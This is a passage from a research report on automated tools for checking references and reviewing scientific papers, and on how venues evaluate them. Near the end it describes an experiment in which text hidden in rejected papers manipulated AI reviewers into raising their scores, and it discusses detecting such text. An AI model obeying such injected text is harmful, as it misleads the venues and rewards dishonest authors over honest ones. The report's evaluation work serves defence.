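2. It searches for the work, starting with the cheapest source. It looks among references it has already confirmed, follows any DOI or arXiv link, queries databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as a record confirms the reference.
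3. It compares the reference with the record field by field. Fixed rules ignore capital letters, punctuation and known abbreviations.
4. It sends any remaining difference to an agent. "Mike" is a common short form of "Michael", so the agent should not treat the name as an error. An extra co-author whom no record mentions would be one.
5. It returns a verdict of confirmed, wrong or unresolved, with the record it found and the field that differs.

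Ordinary software can do the searching and most of the comparing. Language models help mainly with messy PDFs and doubtful matches. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) measured this in CiteTracer, a multi-agent checker. A parser with fixed rules extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time, and an LLM raised that to 98.2%. Giving the model an image of each entry raised title accuracy from 96.5% to 98.5%. When CiteTracer received a clean bibliography file instead of a PDF, it settled about 65% of references without using its judging agents.

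The unresolved verdict matters because a failed search has many innocent causes. İlter reviewed the 326 references that the automatic checks in the second audit had not settled:

| What the reference was | Number |
|---|---|
| Real, as cited or under a later title | 189 |
| Blog post, thesis, technical report or similar | 79 |
| Real, but missing from the databases | 19 |
| Real, but damaged in extraction | 18 |
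| Fabricated | 13 |
| Real, with an altered title or author | 4 |
| Still unresolved | 4 |

İlter also argues for separating "not found" from "not checked", since databases sometimes reject queries. A checker that treats a rejected query as a failed search will wrongly flag honest authors' references whenever the database is busy.

Chimeric references are hard to catch with any one comparison. Two of the nine in İlter's audit had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so following the link appeared to confirm them. Comparing authors caught only two of the nine, because searching for most of the altered titles no longer turned up the real paper. İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

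### CiteAudit: five agents and a yes-or-no verdict

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that follows most of these steps. One agent extracts the references, another looks them up in a store of confirmed ones, and a third searches the web. A fourth agent, the judge, then compares the fields. If the judge doesn't accept the match, a fifth agent searches Google Scholar and publishers' pages, and the judge compares again. The system has no "unresolved" verdict, so it labels a real but obscure work as fake if the search misses it.

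Shi and colleagues built two test sets. The first had 3,586 real references and 2,500 that they had altered, for example by replacing words in the title or adding an author. The second came from actual manuscripts and had 2,889 correct references and 467 false ones, which the researchers confirmed by hand. These are the results on the second set:

| Checker | False references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
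|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% |

CiteAudit's lead here is very large, but it nearly disappears on the first set, where GPT-5.2 alone classified 96.5% of the references correctly and CiteAudit 96.6%. GPT-5.2 caught fewer of the altered references (91.4%, compared with 97.1%), but it wrongly flagged none of the correct ones, while CiteAudit flagged 136.

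Strangely, the same model went from no false alarms to flagging almost half of the correct references. Messier formatting in real manuscripts probably explains some of the change. Shi and colleagues also found that chat models did not reliably search when told to, so much of CiteAudit's advantage may come from making the search compulsory. Shi and colleagues did not compare it with a single model that had the same search results, which would have shown whether the five agents matter.

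Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both sets. But it wrongly flagged 17% of the correct references in the first set and 47% in the second. The first set is therefore much too easy as a test of false alarms, which do the most harm to honest authors.

### CiteTracer: a verdict for missing evidence

CiteTracer adds a third verdict, "potential", for cases a person should check. These include nicknames, blog posts, and minor details such as page numbers that no database records. After the rules compare the fields, the system sends each doubtful reference to one of three judges, which specialise in valid, potential and hallucinated references.

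Li and colleagues tested it on 2,450 references made from real ones. Some had only harmless formatting changes, some had an error in one field, and some were ambiguous. The table shows how often each system labeled a reference as hallucinated.

| System and input | False references | Correct references | Ambiguous references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer, bibliography file | 99.8% | 3.3% | 0% |
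| GPT-5.5, bibliography file | 96.7% | 5.9% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, bibliography file | 86.9% | 2.3% | 53.1% |
| CiteTracer, PDF | 99.8% | 6.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, PDF | 90.0% | 4.9% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, PDF | 79.9% | 2.0% | 51.8% |

CiteTracer missed almost no false references, but on PDFs it wrongly flagged 69 correct ones, compared with 50 for GPT-5.5 and 20 for Claude. Its clearest advantage was on ambiguous references, which the single models usually labeled as hallucinated.

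That advantage may depend on how Li and colleagues made the test. They used the same list of error types to create the references and to write the judges' instructions. On a second set of 1,000 biomedical references, GPT-5.5 came close to CiteTracer on ambiguous cases, with an F1 of 92.8 compared with 94.2. On the main set, the scores were 43.8 and 95.8.

Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When one general judge replaced the three specialists, the F1 for ambiguous references fell from 95.8 to 20.8, even though the search results stayed the same. This is the best evidence that the extra agents help, though the detailed rules and worked examples in the specialists' prompts may matter more than having separate agents. Removing either the web search or the scholarly databases also lowered performance substantially.

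For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used 957 fabricated references from 688 submissions that two conferences had rejected for containing such references. CiteTracer classified 97.1% of these references as "hallucinated" and the rest as "potential", so it passed none as real. The set contained no correct references, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

### Two lighter checkers

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a checker that uses no agents or generative AI. A small model labels the parts of each reference, and the program then searches arXiv, DBLP (computer science) and the ACL Anthology (language processing) for a title that is at least 90% similar. This takes at most 35 seconds per paper on an ordinary laptop. The checker also works offline, so a reviewer can use it without sending a confidential manuscript to an outside company.

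HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, so it can't catch a real title with false authors. Sakai and colleagues confirmed that it detects the false references they had found at EMNLP 2025, but they did not measure its false alarms.

The checker on AtomGPT, a website with AI tools for materials scientists, uses one small language model to split a reference into fields. It then looks for similar papers in one database, Semantic Scholar, and calculates a score from 0 to 100:

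score = 0.60 × title match + 0.25 × author match + 0.15 × journal match

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 "partial", and anything lower "likely hallucinated". Neralla and colleagues tested this scoring on GPTZero's 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS. It rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified, so it flagged 94% if a partial match counts as a flag. The test included no correct references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

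The six misses show a weakness in the formula. When a reference names no journal, the tool uses the title match in place of a journal match. A fabricated reference with a perfect title and a third of its authors correct then gets 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, enough to pass. False authors exposed most of the other fabrications, whose titles often closely resembled real ones. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight, which would need no extra agents.

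No study has run all four checkers on the same test, but the results suggest that one small model with one database can flag most invented references as suspicious. The larger systems, which use more agents, seem to miss fewer. CiteTracer also identifies which field of a reference is wrong and distinguishes missing evidence from contradicting evidence. It takes only about 80 seconds to check a list of 39 references.

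Simpler tools can wrongly flag many correct references. Badalova and Mayr ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents. HalluCiteChecker found 18 of the 33 problematic references and wrongly flagged 20 of the 71 good ones. RefChecker, which uses an LLM to search the web for suspicious cases, found 32 but wrongly flagged 36. The worst of the five wrongly flagged 53. Three documents are too few to estimate precise rates, but even the best of these results would be unacceptable in a system that rejected papers automatically.

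### A hundred false alarms for each affected paper

Even a much better checker would mostly raise false alarms, because fabricated references are rare. The biomedical audit checked about 39 references per paper, and one paper in 277 had a fabricated reference in early 2026. A checker therefore has to go through about 277 × 39 = 10,803 references to find one affected paper. If it wrongly flags 1% of the real ones, it raises about 108 false alarms for each affected paper.

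| Real references wrongly flagged | False alarms per affected paper | Papers with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 4% |
| 1% | 108 | 32% |
| 5% | 540 | 86% |

The last column assumes that false alarms occur independently. In practice they cluster in papers with unusual formatting or many obscure sources, so fewer papers would have any, but some would have many.

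CiteAudit and CiteTracer wrongly flagged between 3% and 7% of correct references in the tests above. Those tests were probably harder than checking an ordinary reference list, since Li and colleagues had reformatted about two thirds of their correct references. Still, neither system is close to the 0.01% false-alarm rate at which about half of the alarms would be real.

A reference checker's flags are more often correct where false references are more common. If a checker caught every false reference and wrongly flagged 1% of real ones, about 28% of its flags would be correct at the rate of false references Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, and about 66% at the rate they estimate for SSRN.

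A very strict definition of a false reference can also solve the problem. According to CIDRAP, the automated system in the biomedical audit had a precision of 91%. If that holds for the whole audit, the system wrongly flagged only about four in every million real references. It did this by requiring both a mismatched identifier and a missing title, so it probably failed to catch many fabrications.

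For most checkers, then, a person has to confirm each flag before anyone acts on it. *Testing Our Foundations* checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. If each check takes five minutes, an editor would spend nine hours on 108 false alarms for every affected paper. Authors who run the same checker before submitting would see only one false alarm for every two or three papers, and could usually settle it in a minute by opening the source. It therefore takes the least work to have authors check their references first and the journal or conference repeat the check later.

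### What conferences and arXiv do about a flag

Several conferences now reject papers for fabricated references, and some say that people check the references first. ACL, a leading language-processing conference, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged the references, and senior committee members confirmed each case. ACL then rejected the papers, which must go through the normal process again if their authors resubmit them.

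GPTZero announced that EMNLP has arranged to have every entry in every submitted bibliography checked. Senior committee members examine the flagged entries. One unverifiable reference may lead to rejection, and the authors may lose the right to submit to the conference in 2026 and 2027. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejected 647 submissions for them in 2026, according to a count by Li and colleagues.

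NeurIPS was more hesitant about the 53 papers that GPTZero found after acceptance. Its board said it was "actively monitoring developments", according to the critical blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

The preprint server arXiv can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model, including citations to nonexistent papers. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence" and that software only identifies suspect papers. After the suspension, arXiv may accept only work that has already passed peer review from these authors, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

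Such a rule will be hard to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts welcome the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent citations got past arXiv's moderators during their study period, which ended before the announcement. Journals rarely correct such citations after publication either. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the biomedical papers his team had flagged were still uncorrected.

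Because the penalties are so heavy, an unresolved reference should never count as evidence against an author. A pipeline should report the nearest record it found and the field that differs, and give the author a chance to supply the source. Li and colleagues point out that even a confirmed fabrication doesn't prove intent. It is also weak evidence about whether the rest of the paper is sound.

### Does the cited work support the claim?

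Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work, because the checker has to read the source. Suppose the hospital paper's introduction cites the earlier study as evidence that weather data improve forecasts, but the study found no improvement. Every checker described above would pass the reference, because its title, authors and DOI are correct.

A support check first isolates the exact claim, which can be difficult when one sentence makes two claims and cites three papers. It then retrieves the cited source's full text, finds the relevant passages and compares the claim with them. Skepthical's verdicts, which range from supported to contradicted or unrelated, are sensible, but a checker also needs a verdict for sources it could not read.

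Paywalls are the first obstacle, because the checker may be able to read only the abstract. An abstract might mention hospital forecasts but not weather, for example. The study could still support the claim about weather, because the result may be in a table later in the paper. Preprint servers provide free copies in some fields, but much of the work in medicine and the humanities is harder to get, and books are harder still.

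Long documents are also hard to check by keyword search. A search for "weather" and "improve" can miss a table that lists error rates "with meteorological inputs". It can also return a sentence describing someone else's result, which the model may then credit to the cited study. Giving the model the whole text avoids some of these mistakes but costs more, and models can miss details in a long paper.

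Losses at each stage compound. Suppose a checker can obtain 70% of the sources, finds the right passage in 80% of those, and judges the match correctly 90% of the time. It will catch only about half of the unsupported claims (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 50%). A perfect judge would raise that to only 56%, while access to every source would raise it to 72%. Adding a panel of judges therefore helps little if the pipeline can't open the papers.

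The choice of which statements to check also matters, since it accounted for most of the errors that Skepthical's citation audit missed. A pipeline with a limited budget should therefore check that every reference exists, but check whether sources support the paper's claims only for those that matter most to its argument. For each of these claims, it should show the paper's sentence next to the source passage, so that a reviewer can judge the match without searching for the passage.

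As writing tools improve, real references that don't support the claims they're cited for may become a larger problem than invented ones. Tay found that academic search tools seldom invent references but still miscite real papers in this way. A database lookup can't catch this error, and even a careful human reader may miss it if the cited paper sounds relevant.

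## Testing a pipeline against its best single model

The studies so far tested different systems on different papers, so their detection rates can't be compared directly. A conference or journal considering a pipeline needs to run its own test, using papers like the ones it receives, to see whether the pipeline does better than the best single model it could use instead.

### A test that a venue could run

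A conference that receives papers like the hospital study could run the test in six steps:

1. Collect about 60 recent papers, all published after the training cutoff of every model in the test. A model that has read the original might recognise an altered sentence from memory.
2. Plant errors in copies of each paper. They should cover several types (citations, numbers, mathematics, reasoning, omissions) and several levels of severity.
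3. Keep two control copies of each paper. One is unaltered, and the other has only harmless edits, such as different spelling or layout.
4. Run the pipeline, the best single model with a good prompt, a group of single-model reviews that costs as much as the pipeline, and versions of the pipeline that each lack one component.
5. Grade the reviews without knowing which system wrote them.
6. Compare the systems paper by paper, and work out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

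One copy can contain several errors. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the severity of a copy's other errors had no measurable effect on whether a reviewer caught a given one. But they graded severity separately for each type of error, so a "subtle" citation error may be easier or harder to find than a "subtle" mathematical one. The organisers should report results for each type separately.

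Agents with web access are a risk because, as Teo and colleagues point out, they could find the original paper online and compare it with the altered copy.

The unaltered copies show how often a system reports errors in sound work. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) had three open models check published articles from eight journals for "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported such errors in almost every article. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that used only altered papers and required only a yes-or-no answer on whether each contained an error.

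Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared reviews of original papers with reviews of copies that had harmless edits. Only 27% to 57% of the distinct statements appeared in both reviews, depending on the system. Some of the difference between two systems on a single paper may therefore be noise.

The organisers should choose the best single model and write its prompt using papers that are not in the test set. If they pick the model that scores highest on the test papers, its score will be partly luck.

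Reviews pooled from several runs are a stronger baseline than one model call, but their comments take longer to check. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten runs that together list about 100 possible problems, only one of which is a critical error.

Longer lists also raise the detection rate. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a set of 713 planted errors, models ranked up to ten suspect passages per paper. GPT-5's first choice contained the planted error 9.0% of the time, and its full list did 39.1% of the time. A fair comparison should therefore limit the number of comments as well as the cost.

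*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer that reads a paper section by section, with a shared memory of the whole document. Removing the memory reduced the share of planted errors it found by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the models. For errors that can only be found by comparing sections, the share fell by 5 to 10 points.

This method can underrate components that do the same job. If two audit steps catch the same false comments, removing either one changes little, but removing both could change a lot.

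### When a ten-point lead is not significant

Suppose a small trial uses ten papers with ten planted errors each. The single model finds 55 of the 100 errors, and the pipeline finds 65.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Pipeline | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Difference | +6 | +5 | +3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

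The pipeline's seemingly large lead comes entirely from papers 1 and 2. On the other eight, it found one fewer error than the single model. A different sample of papers might have shown no lead.

A paired bootstrap measures this uncertainty. A program draws ten papers at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some papers appear more than once and others not at all. It adds up the differences for the papers it drew, then repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the totals gives a 95% confidence interval.

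Here the interval runs from about −6 to +27 points, and the pipeline is level or behind in about 13% of the draws. Since the interval includes zero, the lead is not statistically significant. If the pipeline had instead found two more errors than the single model on two papers, one more on six and the same number on the other two, the lead would still be ten points, but the interval would run from about 6 to 14.

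The method is "paired" because it keeps both systems' results for a paper together, so a hard paper counts equally against both. The program should draw whole papers, as Nguyen and colleagues did, because errors in the same paper are not independent. For example, a badly converted file can hide several errors at once.

If differences vary as much as those in the table, a venue would need about 60 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point lead. Litvak used ten papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 in each field.

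### Three ways to plant errors

A model created each error in FLAWS by listing a paper's main claims and then altering the text so that one of them no longer held. The same model then searched the altered paper for the error, and Xi and colleagues discarded any error it found. Only 5% of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote passed all the filters. People checked 59 of the final errors from each of the two models used, and judged 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid.

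Tu and colleagues had eight models each plant 10 to 20 errors per paper, of eight types ranging from altered results to exaggerated language. More than ten per paper remained after quality control, so a reviewer has many chances to find something. The researchers also did not remove errors just because the model that planted them could find them.

Dycke and Gurevych studied whether errors in a paper change an ordinary review. They broke the logical connection between a paper's results and its conclusions, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim. They then measured how many comments concerned soundness, what share of the statements were positive, and what score the paper received. They compared the changes in these measures with those caused by harmless edits.

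| | FLAWS | PaperAudit-Bench | Dycke and Gurevych |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in each altered copy | 1 | More than 10 | 1 |
| Planted by | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 | Eight models | GPT-4o-mini |
| Reviewer's task | List up to ten suspect passages | List all errors | Write a normal review |
| Main result | GPT-5 found 39.1% | GPT-5 found 51.4% in one pass | None of 12 systems reacted significantly |

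The 12 systems included one multi-agent reviewer, TreeReviewer. It ran on GPT-4o-mini and reacted slightly less to the flaws than single prompts to the same model, although all of these reactions were tiny. To check their method, Dycke and Gurevych created an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and the method clearly detected its reaction. The method might still have missed a real system that noticed only a few of the flaws. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the design is useful because it tests whether an error affects the final review.

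Tu and colleagues also compared a single pass with more complex setups of the same model. The multi-agent version planned a set of tasks and assigned them to specialist agents.

| Reviewer | Errors planted by | Single pass | Section by section | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o4-mini | 35.1% | 48.4% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | 53.8% | 60.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 67.7% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

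The multi-agent version found the most errors with every model, but it used more computing, and these figures don't include false alarms. Tu and colleagues warn that the multi-agent version can be too critical of borderline issues.

### What planted errors can't show

Language models may plant the kinds of errors that language models notice. In Tu and colleagues' single-pass test, the comparison between reviewers depended heavily on which model had planted the errors. GPT-5 found 72.4% of the errors it had planted itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 39.4% of them. When Claude had planted the errors, each model found about 46%, and Claude's list was more precise (50%, compared with 35% for GPT-5).

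Xi and colleagues excluded results from their ranking when the same model had both planted the errors and searched for them. A venue can also plant errors using models from companies whose models are not in the test. In *SciReview*, domain experts plant the errors, which avoids the problem but takes much more work. *Tampered ML* (2026) saves effort by planting flaws in short experiment proposals, but such proposals can't test whether a reviewer notices a conflict between distant parts of a paper.

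An altered passage may also read oddly. People who checked 50 of Teo and colleagues' planted contradictions thought 34% did not read smoothly from one sentence to the next. A model might flag such a passage because of the awkward transition, without detecting the error itself.

Omissions are particularly hard to plant because a tester can delete only what the authors wrote down. To recreate the fault in the hospital paper, the tester would need to find a paper that listed its excluded hospitals and delete the list. The most damaging omissions often involve information that never appeared in any draft.

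Some omissions are easy to find because reviewers know to look for them. One error type in PaperAudit-Bench covers missing disclosures, such as the computing resources a study used, and GPT-5 in the multi-agent version found 89% of these. The omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test were evidently harder to notice, so a venue should report detection rates for missing expected disclosures separately from those for other missing information.

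Judgments of novelty and significance can't be checked against known correct answers. Experts can compare reviews on these points without knowing who wrote them, but the organisers should not combine the experts' opinions and the detection rate into one score.

### Papers withdrawn for real errors

Papers that their authors later withdrew or corrected provide errors that nobody planted. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of such papers. According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), SPOT contains 91 errors in 83 papers, all acknowledged by the authors. The best result in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, according to Jayaram and colleagues. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* tested models from May and June 2025 on withdrawn papers. Results from that period are now mainly of historical interest.

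Jayaram and colleagues' more recent test used 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, while Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), running on the same model, found 89.7%. PAT divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones. Each reviewing agent checks one segment but has access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports.

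This gap is unlikely to be luck. PAT found ten more errors than the single call and missed three. Even if the single call found all three of those, PAT would have found 13 errors that the single call missed. A split as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The result is strong evidence that PAT beats one call to the same model at finding mathematical errors. It doesn't show that PAT beats a group of calls with the same total budget, and the test didn't measure false alarms. PAT's final agent also uses Google search, which could turn up a withdrawal notice. Teo and colleagues turned off web search in their test for this reason.

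Their system did much worse on a different set of withdrawn papers, but it ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the withdrawal notes were also vague. One note mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9. The system had questioned the proof of that lemma, but the judge did not count this as an exact match.

The matching rule also changed the ranking of the systems, so a venue should choose its rule before it sees any results. Under the strict rule, the reviewer from *The AI Scientist* found 9.0% of the errors and AgentReview found 5.7%. Under the lenient rule, AgentReview found 18.5% and the reviewer from *The AI Scientist* found 13.7%.

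The known errors in withdrawn papers are only those that somebody noticed and the authors admitted, and the papers may contain others. If the authors have published a corrected version, a venue can use it as a control. A reviewer that makes the same complaint about both versions has probably not found the corrected error.

### Agreement with human reviews

A system can resemble human reviewers without being good at finding errors. Teo and colleagues measured the distance between each system and human reviewers in the proportion of criticisms on each topic, with zero meaning identical proportions. The table compares these distances with the share of errors each system found in withdrawn papers under the lenient rule.

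| System | Distance from human criticisms | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| AgentReview | 0.058 | 18.5% |
| LLM-Review | 0.072 | 5.2% |
| Multi-Layered Review | 0.164 | 26.1% |
| Reviewer from *The AI Scientist* | 0.306 | 13.7% |

Multi-Layered Review found the most errors but ranked third in similarity to human reviewers. LLM-Review ranked second in similarity but found the fewest errors, partly because it truncates long papers. Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern, and they used different models. But a venue that chose by similarity would have ranked LLM-Review above Multi-Layered Review, which found five times as many errors.

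Human reviewers often comment on clarity and novelty but seldom check every calculation. A system scored on how well it imitates them can therefore do well by making general remarks instead of checking the calculations.

Agreement with human reviewers is still useful for checking scores. If a system finds many errors but gives low scores to papers that experienced reviewers consider excellent, an area chair needs to know. Tu and colleagues added error detection to a review system and compared its ranking of 50 submissions with the human ranking. The correlation rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, so better error reports did not make the scores much more reliable.

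### Judges that share a model family with the reviewers

Testing five systems on 60 papers produces hundreds of reviews, so most researchers use a language model to grade them. If the grading model is from the same family as one of the systems, it may interpret that system's wording more accurately or make the same mistakes. Tu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.1 to match comments with planted errors, and GPT-5 was one of the strongest reviewers in their test.

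An answer key limits this problem, because the judge only has to check whether a comment describes a known error. The risk is greater when the judge picks the better of two reviews or decides whether a complaint about an unaltered paper is true.

Even with an answer key, the judge can create a false difference between two systems. Suppose each system finds 80% of the errors, but the judge recognises 95% of one system's correct comments and 85% of the other's. Their reported detection rates will be 76% and 68%.

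Teo and colleagues measured how often their judge, OpenAI's o3, made mistakes. It almost never credited a detection on an unaltered paper, but it recognised only 86.8% of their own system's correct detections. The automatic method in FLAWS did better, matching the human verdict in 246 of the 253 cases where two annotators agreed.

A venue should use judges from at least two companies, preferably ones with no models in the test. People should also check a sample of the judges' verdicts on each system, including errors the judges marked as missed. If they check only the credited detections, they won't notice a judge that is too strict with one system.

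### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

The ICML 2026 position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews because they fail two necessary conditions. The reviews must preserve the variety of expert opinion, and authors must not be able to raise their scores easily without improving the science.

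To test the first condition, they converted each review into a list of numbers representing its wording and content, then measured how similar the lists were. In simulated reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, the average similarity between AI reviews of the same paper was 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also unusually alike. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

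The effect was much smaller among real reviews. In a set of 75,800 ICLR reviews, those that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 to each other, compared with 0.467 for the others. This difference grew when the researchers compared only weaknesses and questions, so the reviews' standard summaries of the papers do not explain it. The simulated reviewers all used the same prompt, which probably made their reviews more alike.

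Human scores also predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. When one accepted paper was compared with one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Area chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, which would exaggerate this difference.

For the second condition, a language model rewrote the 60 papers without any new experiments, which Baumann and colleagues call "paper laundering". Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Most changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or more emphatic wording, but some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support.

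Clearer writing arguably deserves a higher score, but AI reviewers supplied all the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also have preferred the new versions. The average gain is also smaller than the 1.2-point difference between the average scores from GPT and Claude. But a conference would have a problem if authors could gain almost half a point for about 25 cents without improving their research.

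### Does a panel resist manipulation better?

As with ordinary errors, a panel resists a trick only to the extent that the trick works on different members for different papers. Averaging scores can even make a shared weakness matter more. Suppose a rewrite raises every reviewer's score by 0.45 points, and each score also has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging nine reviewers' scores reduces that standard deviation to 0.33 points but leaves the gain at 0.45. The rewritten paper is therefore more likely to outscore an equally good rival with nine reviewers than with one.

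All three reviewing models in Baumann and colleagues' experiment raised more scores than they lowered, so a mixed panel of them would probably have been vulnerable too. The researchers argue that human reviewers are less vulnerable because a trick that works on one person may not work on the next.

Teo and colleagues took 50 rejected papers and added text meant to manipulate automated reviewers. The text strongly affected all four systems they tested. The average score from *The AI Scientist*'s reviewer, which combines several reviews, rose by 1.32 points. The average from Multi-Layered Review, which used a single agent, rose by only 0.26, but its scores on individual papers changed much more than that average suggests. These results give no reason to think panels resist manipulation better than single reviewers. They don't prove panels are worse either, because the systems used different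 models.

The best-documented defence is detecting the manipulation, which Multi-Layered Review did in only 8 of the 50 papers. In those cases, it usually treated the manipulation as a serious ethical violation. Teo and colleagues attribute the detections partly to careful reading and partly to the system receiving each paper as both text and an image, because the added text was not visible in the image. They did not test these explanations separately.

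Another possible defence is a meta-reviewer that reads only the reviews. The reviewer from *The AI Scientist* has one, and Teo and colleagues think it may have limited the effect on the review's text. But a meta-reviewer can still pass on praise from reviewers that were fooled, and the system's own score rose substantially.

AgentReview's score rose by only 0.43 points under manipulation, but the system scores nearly every paper between 4 and 6. The small rise doesn't show that it reviews well, because a system that gave every paper a 5 would be immune to manipulation and still couldn't tell good papers from bad ones.

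None of these defences would detect an ordinary rewrite, which hides nothing and may break no conference rule. Leaving scores out of AI reviews removes the most direct reward for such a rewrite. Pooling error reports should also be harder to manipulate than voting, because an author trying to conceal an error would have to make every reviewer miss or omit it. Both experiments measured scores, so this advantage is still untested.

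A venue can add manipulated copies of papers to its own test. It should measure how much the scores change, how many planted errors the system still reports, and how often it accuses authors whose papers were not altered. The people who prepare the copies should use several manipulation methods and not tell the pipeline's developers which ones.

### The case for use with safeguards

Jayaram and colleagues argue that human reviewing can't keep up with the number of papers and that AI has to help check them. They also point out that human decisions are inconsistent. When two committees at NeurIPS 2021 judged the same papers separately, they disagreed on 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35%.

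Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors vary from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas AI models make many of the same errors. They add that better models alone would not justify automation, because a venue would still have to decide who is accountable for a bad decision.

The two groups agree on more than the position paper's title suggests. Baumann and colleagues accept AI for tasks whose results people can verify quickly, such as finding invented references, and say that error detectors may help authors check their own manuscripts. They want venues to test for manipulation, show an acceptable false-positive rate, and publish the prompts and model versions used before letting an AI system influence decisions.

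Their concern about false positives is partly out of date. They cite rates as high as 35% from a 2025 report, but most of the systems Zubeldia and colleagues tested had rates below 10%. The two figures may rest on different definitions of a false positive, and a low average can hide a high rate in one field or for one type of error.

The main disagreement is about AI systems that write full reviews. Jayaram and colleagues distinguish four roles for AI: a tool for authors, a tool for reviewers, a supporting reviewer, and full automation. They think PAT can already fill the first two, and they expect a gradual move to the third, in which AI checks proofs and experiments while a human area chair decides. They treat letting the AI also give ratings or recommend acceptance as a separate step.

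The evidence on rewriting is about ratings, so it is a good reason to keep AI scores out of decisions but a much weaker reason to ignore an error report that an area chair can check against the paper. The similarity between AI reviews is a problem for both versions, because replacing several human reviewers with AI ones would probably reduce the range of criticisms the area chair sees.

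## What happened when conferences and journals used AI reviewers

AAAI ran the first large trial of AI in the role of supporting reviewer when its pipeline reviewed 22,977 papers for the 2026 conference.

### How AAAI produced 22,977 reviews in a day

Biswas and colleagues used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to write every part of the review. Two of the five main stages, on evaluations and correctness, could run Python code. The significance stage could search the web for related work, with instructions to ignore preprints. The five stages plus the draft, self-critique and revision required at least eight calls to the model per paper.

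The team ran the main stages on 30% of the papers and inspected the results before running the rest. The full run took less than 24 hours, and OpenAI donated the computing. A smaller model, o4-mini, then checked each finished review for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and details that revealed the authors' names. People inspected every review it flagged. This check could not catch scientific mistakes because o4-mini never saw the papers.

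The reviews rarely gave false references. In a random sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, GPTZero's software flagged ten of the citations. The team looked these up and found that nine were correct and one named the wrong venue for a real paper.

The AI review arrived in the first of the conference's two rounds, together with at least two human reviews. A false complaint could do the most harm in that round, because authors could not reply until their paper had passed it.

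### What authors and committee members thought

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. About a third were about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated statements from −2 to 2. The table shows how far ahead the AI reviews were on average, with negative numbers where human reviews did better.

| Quality | Advantage of AI reviews |
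|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
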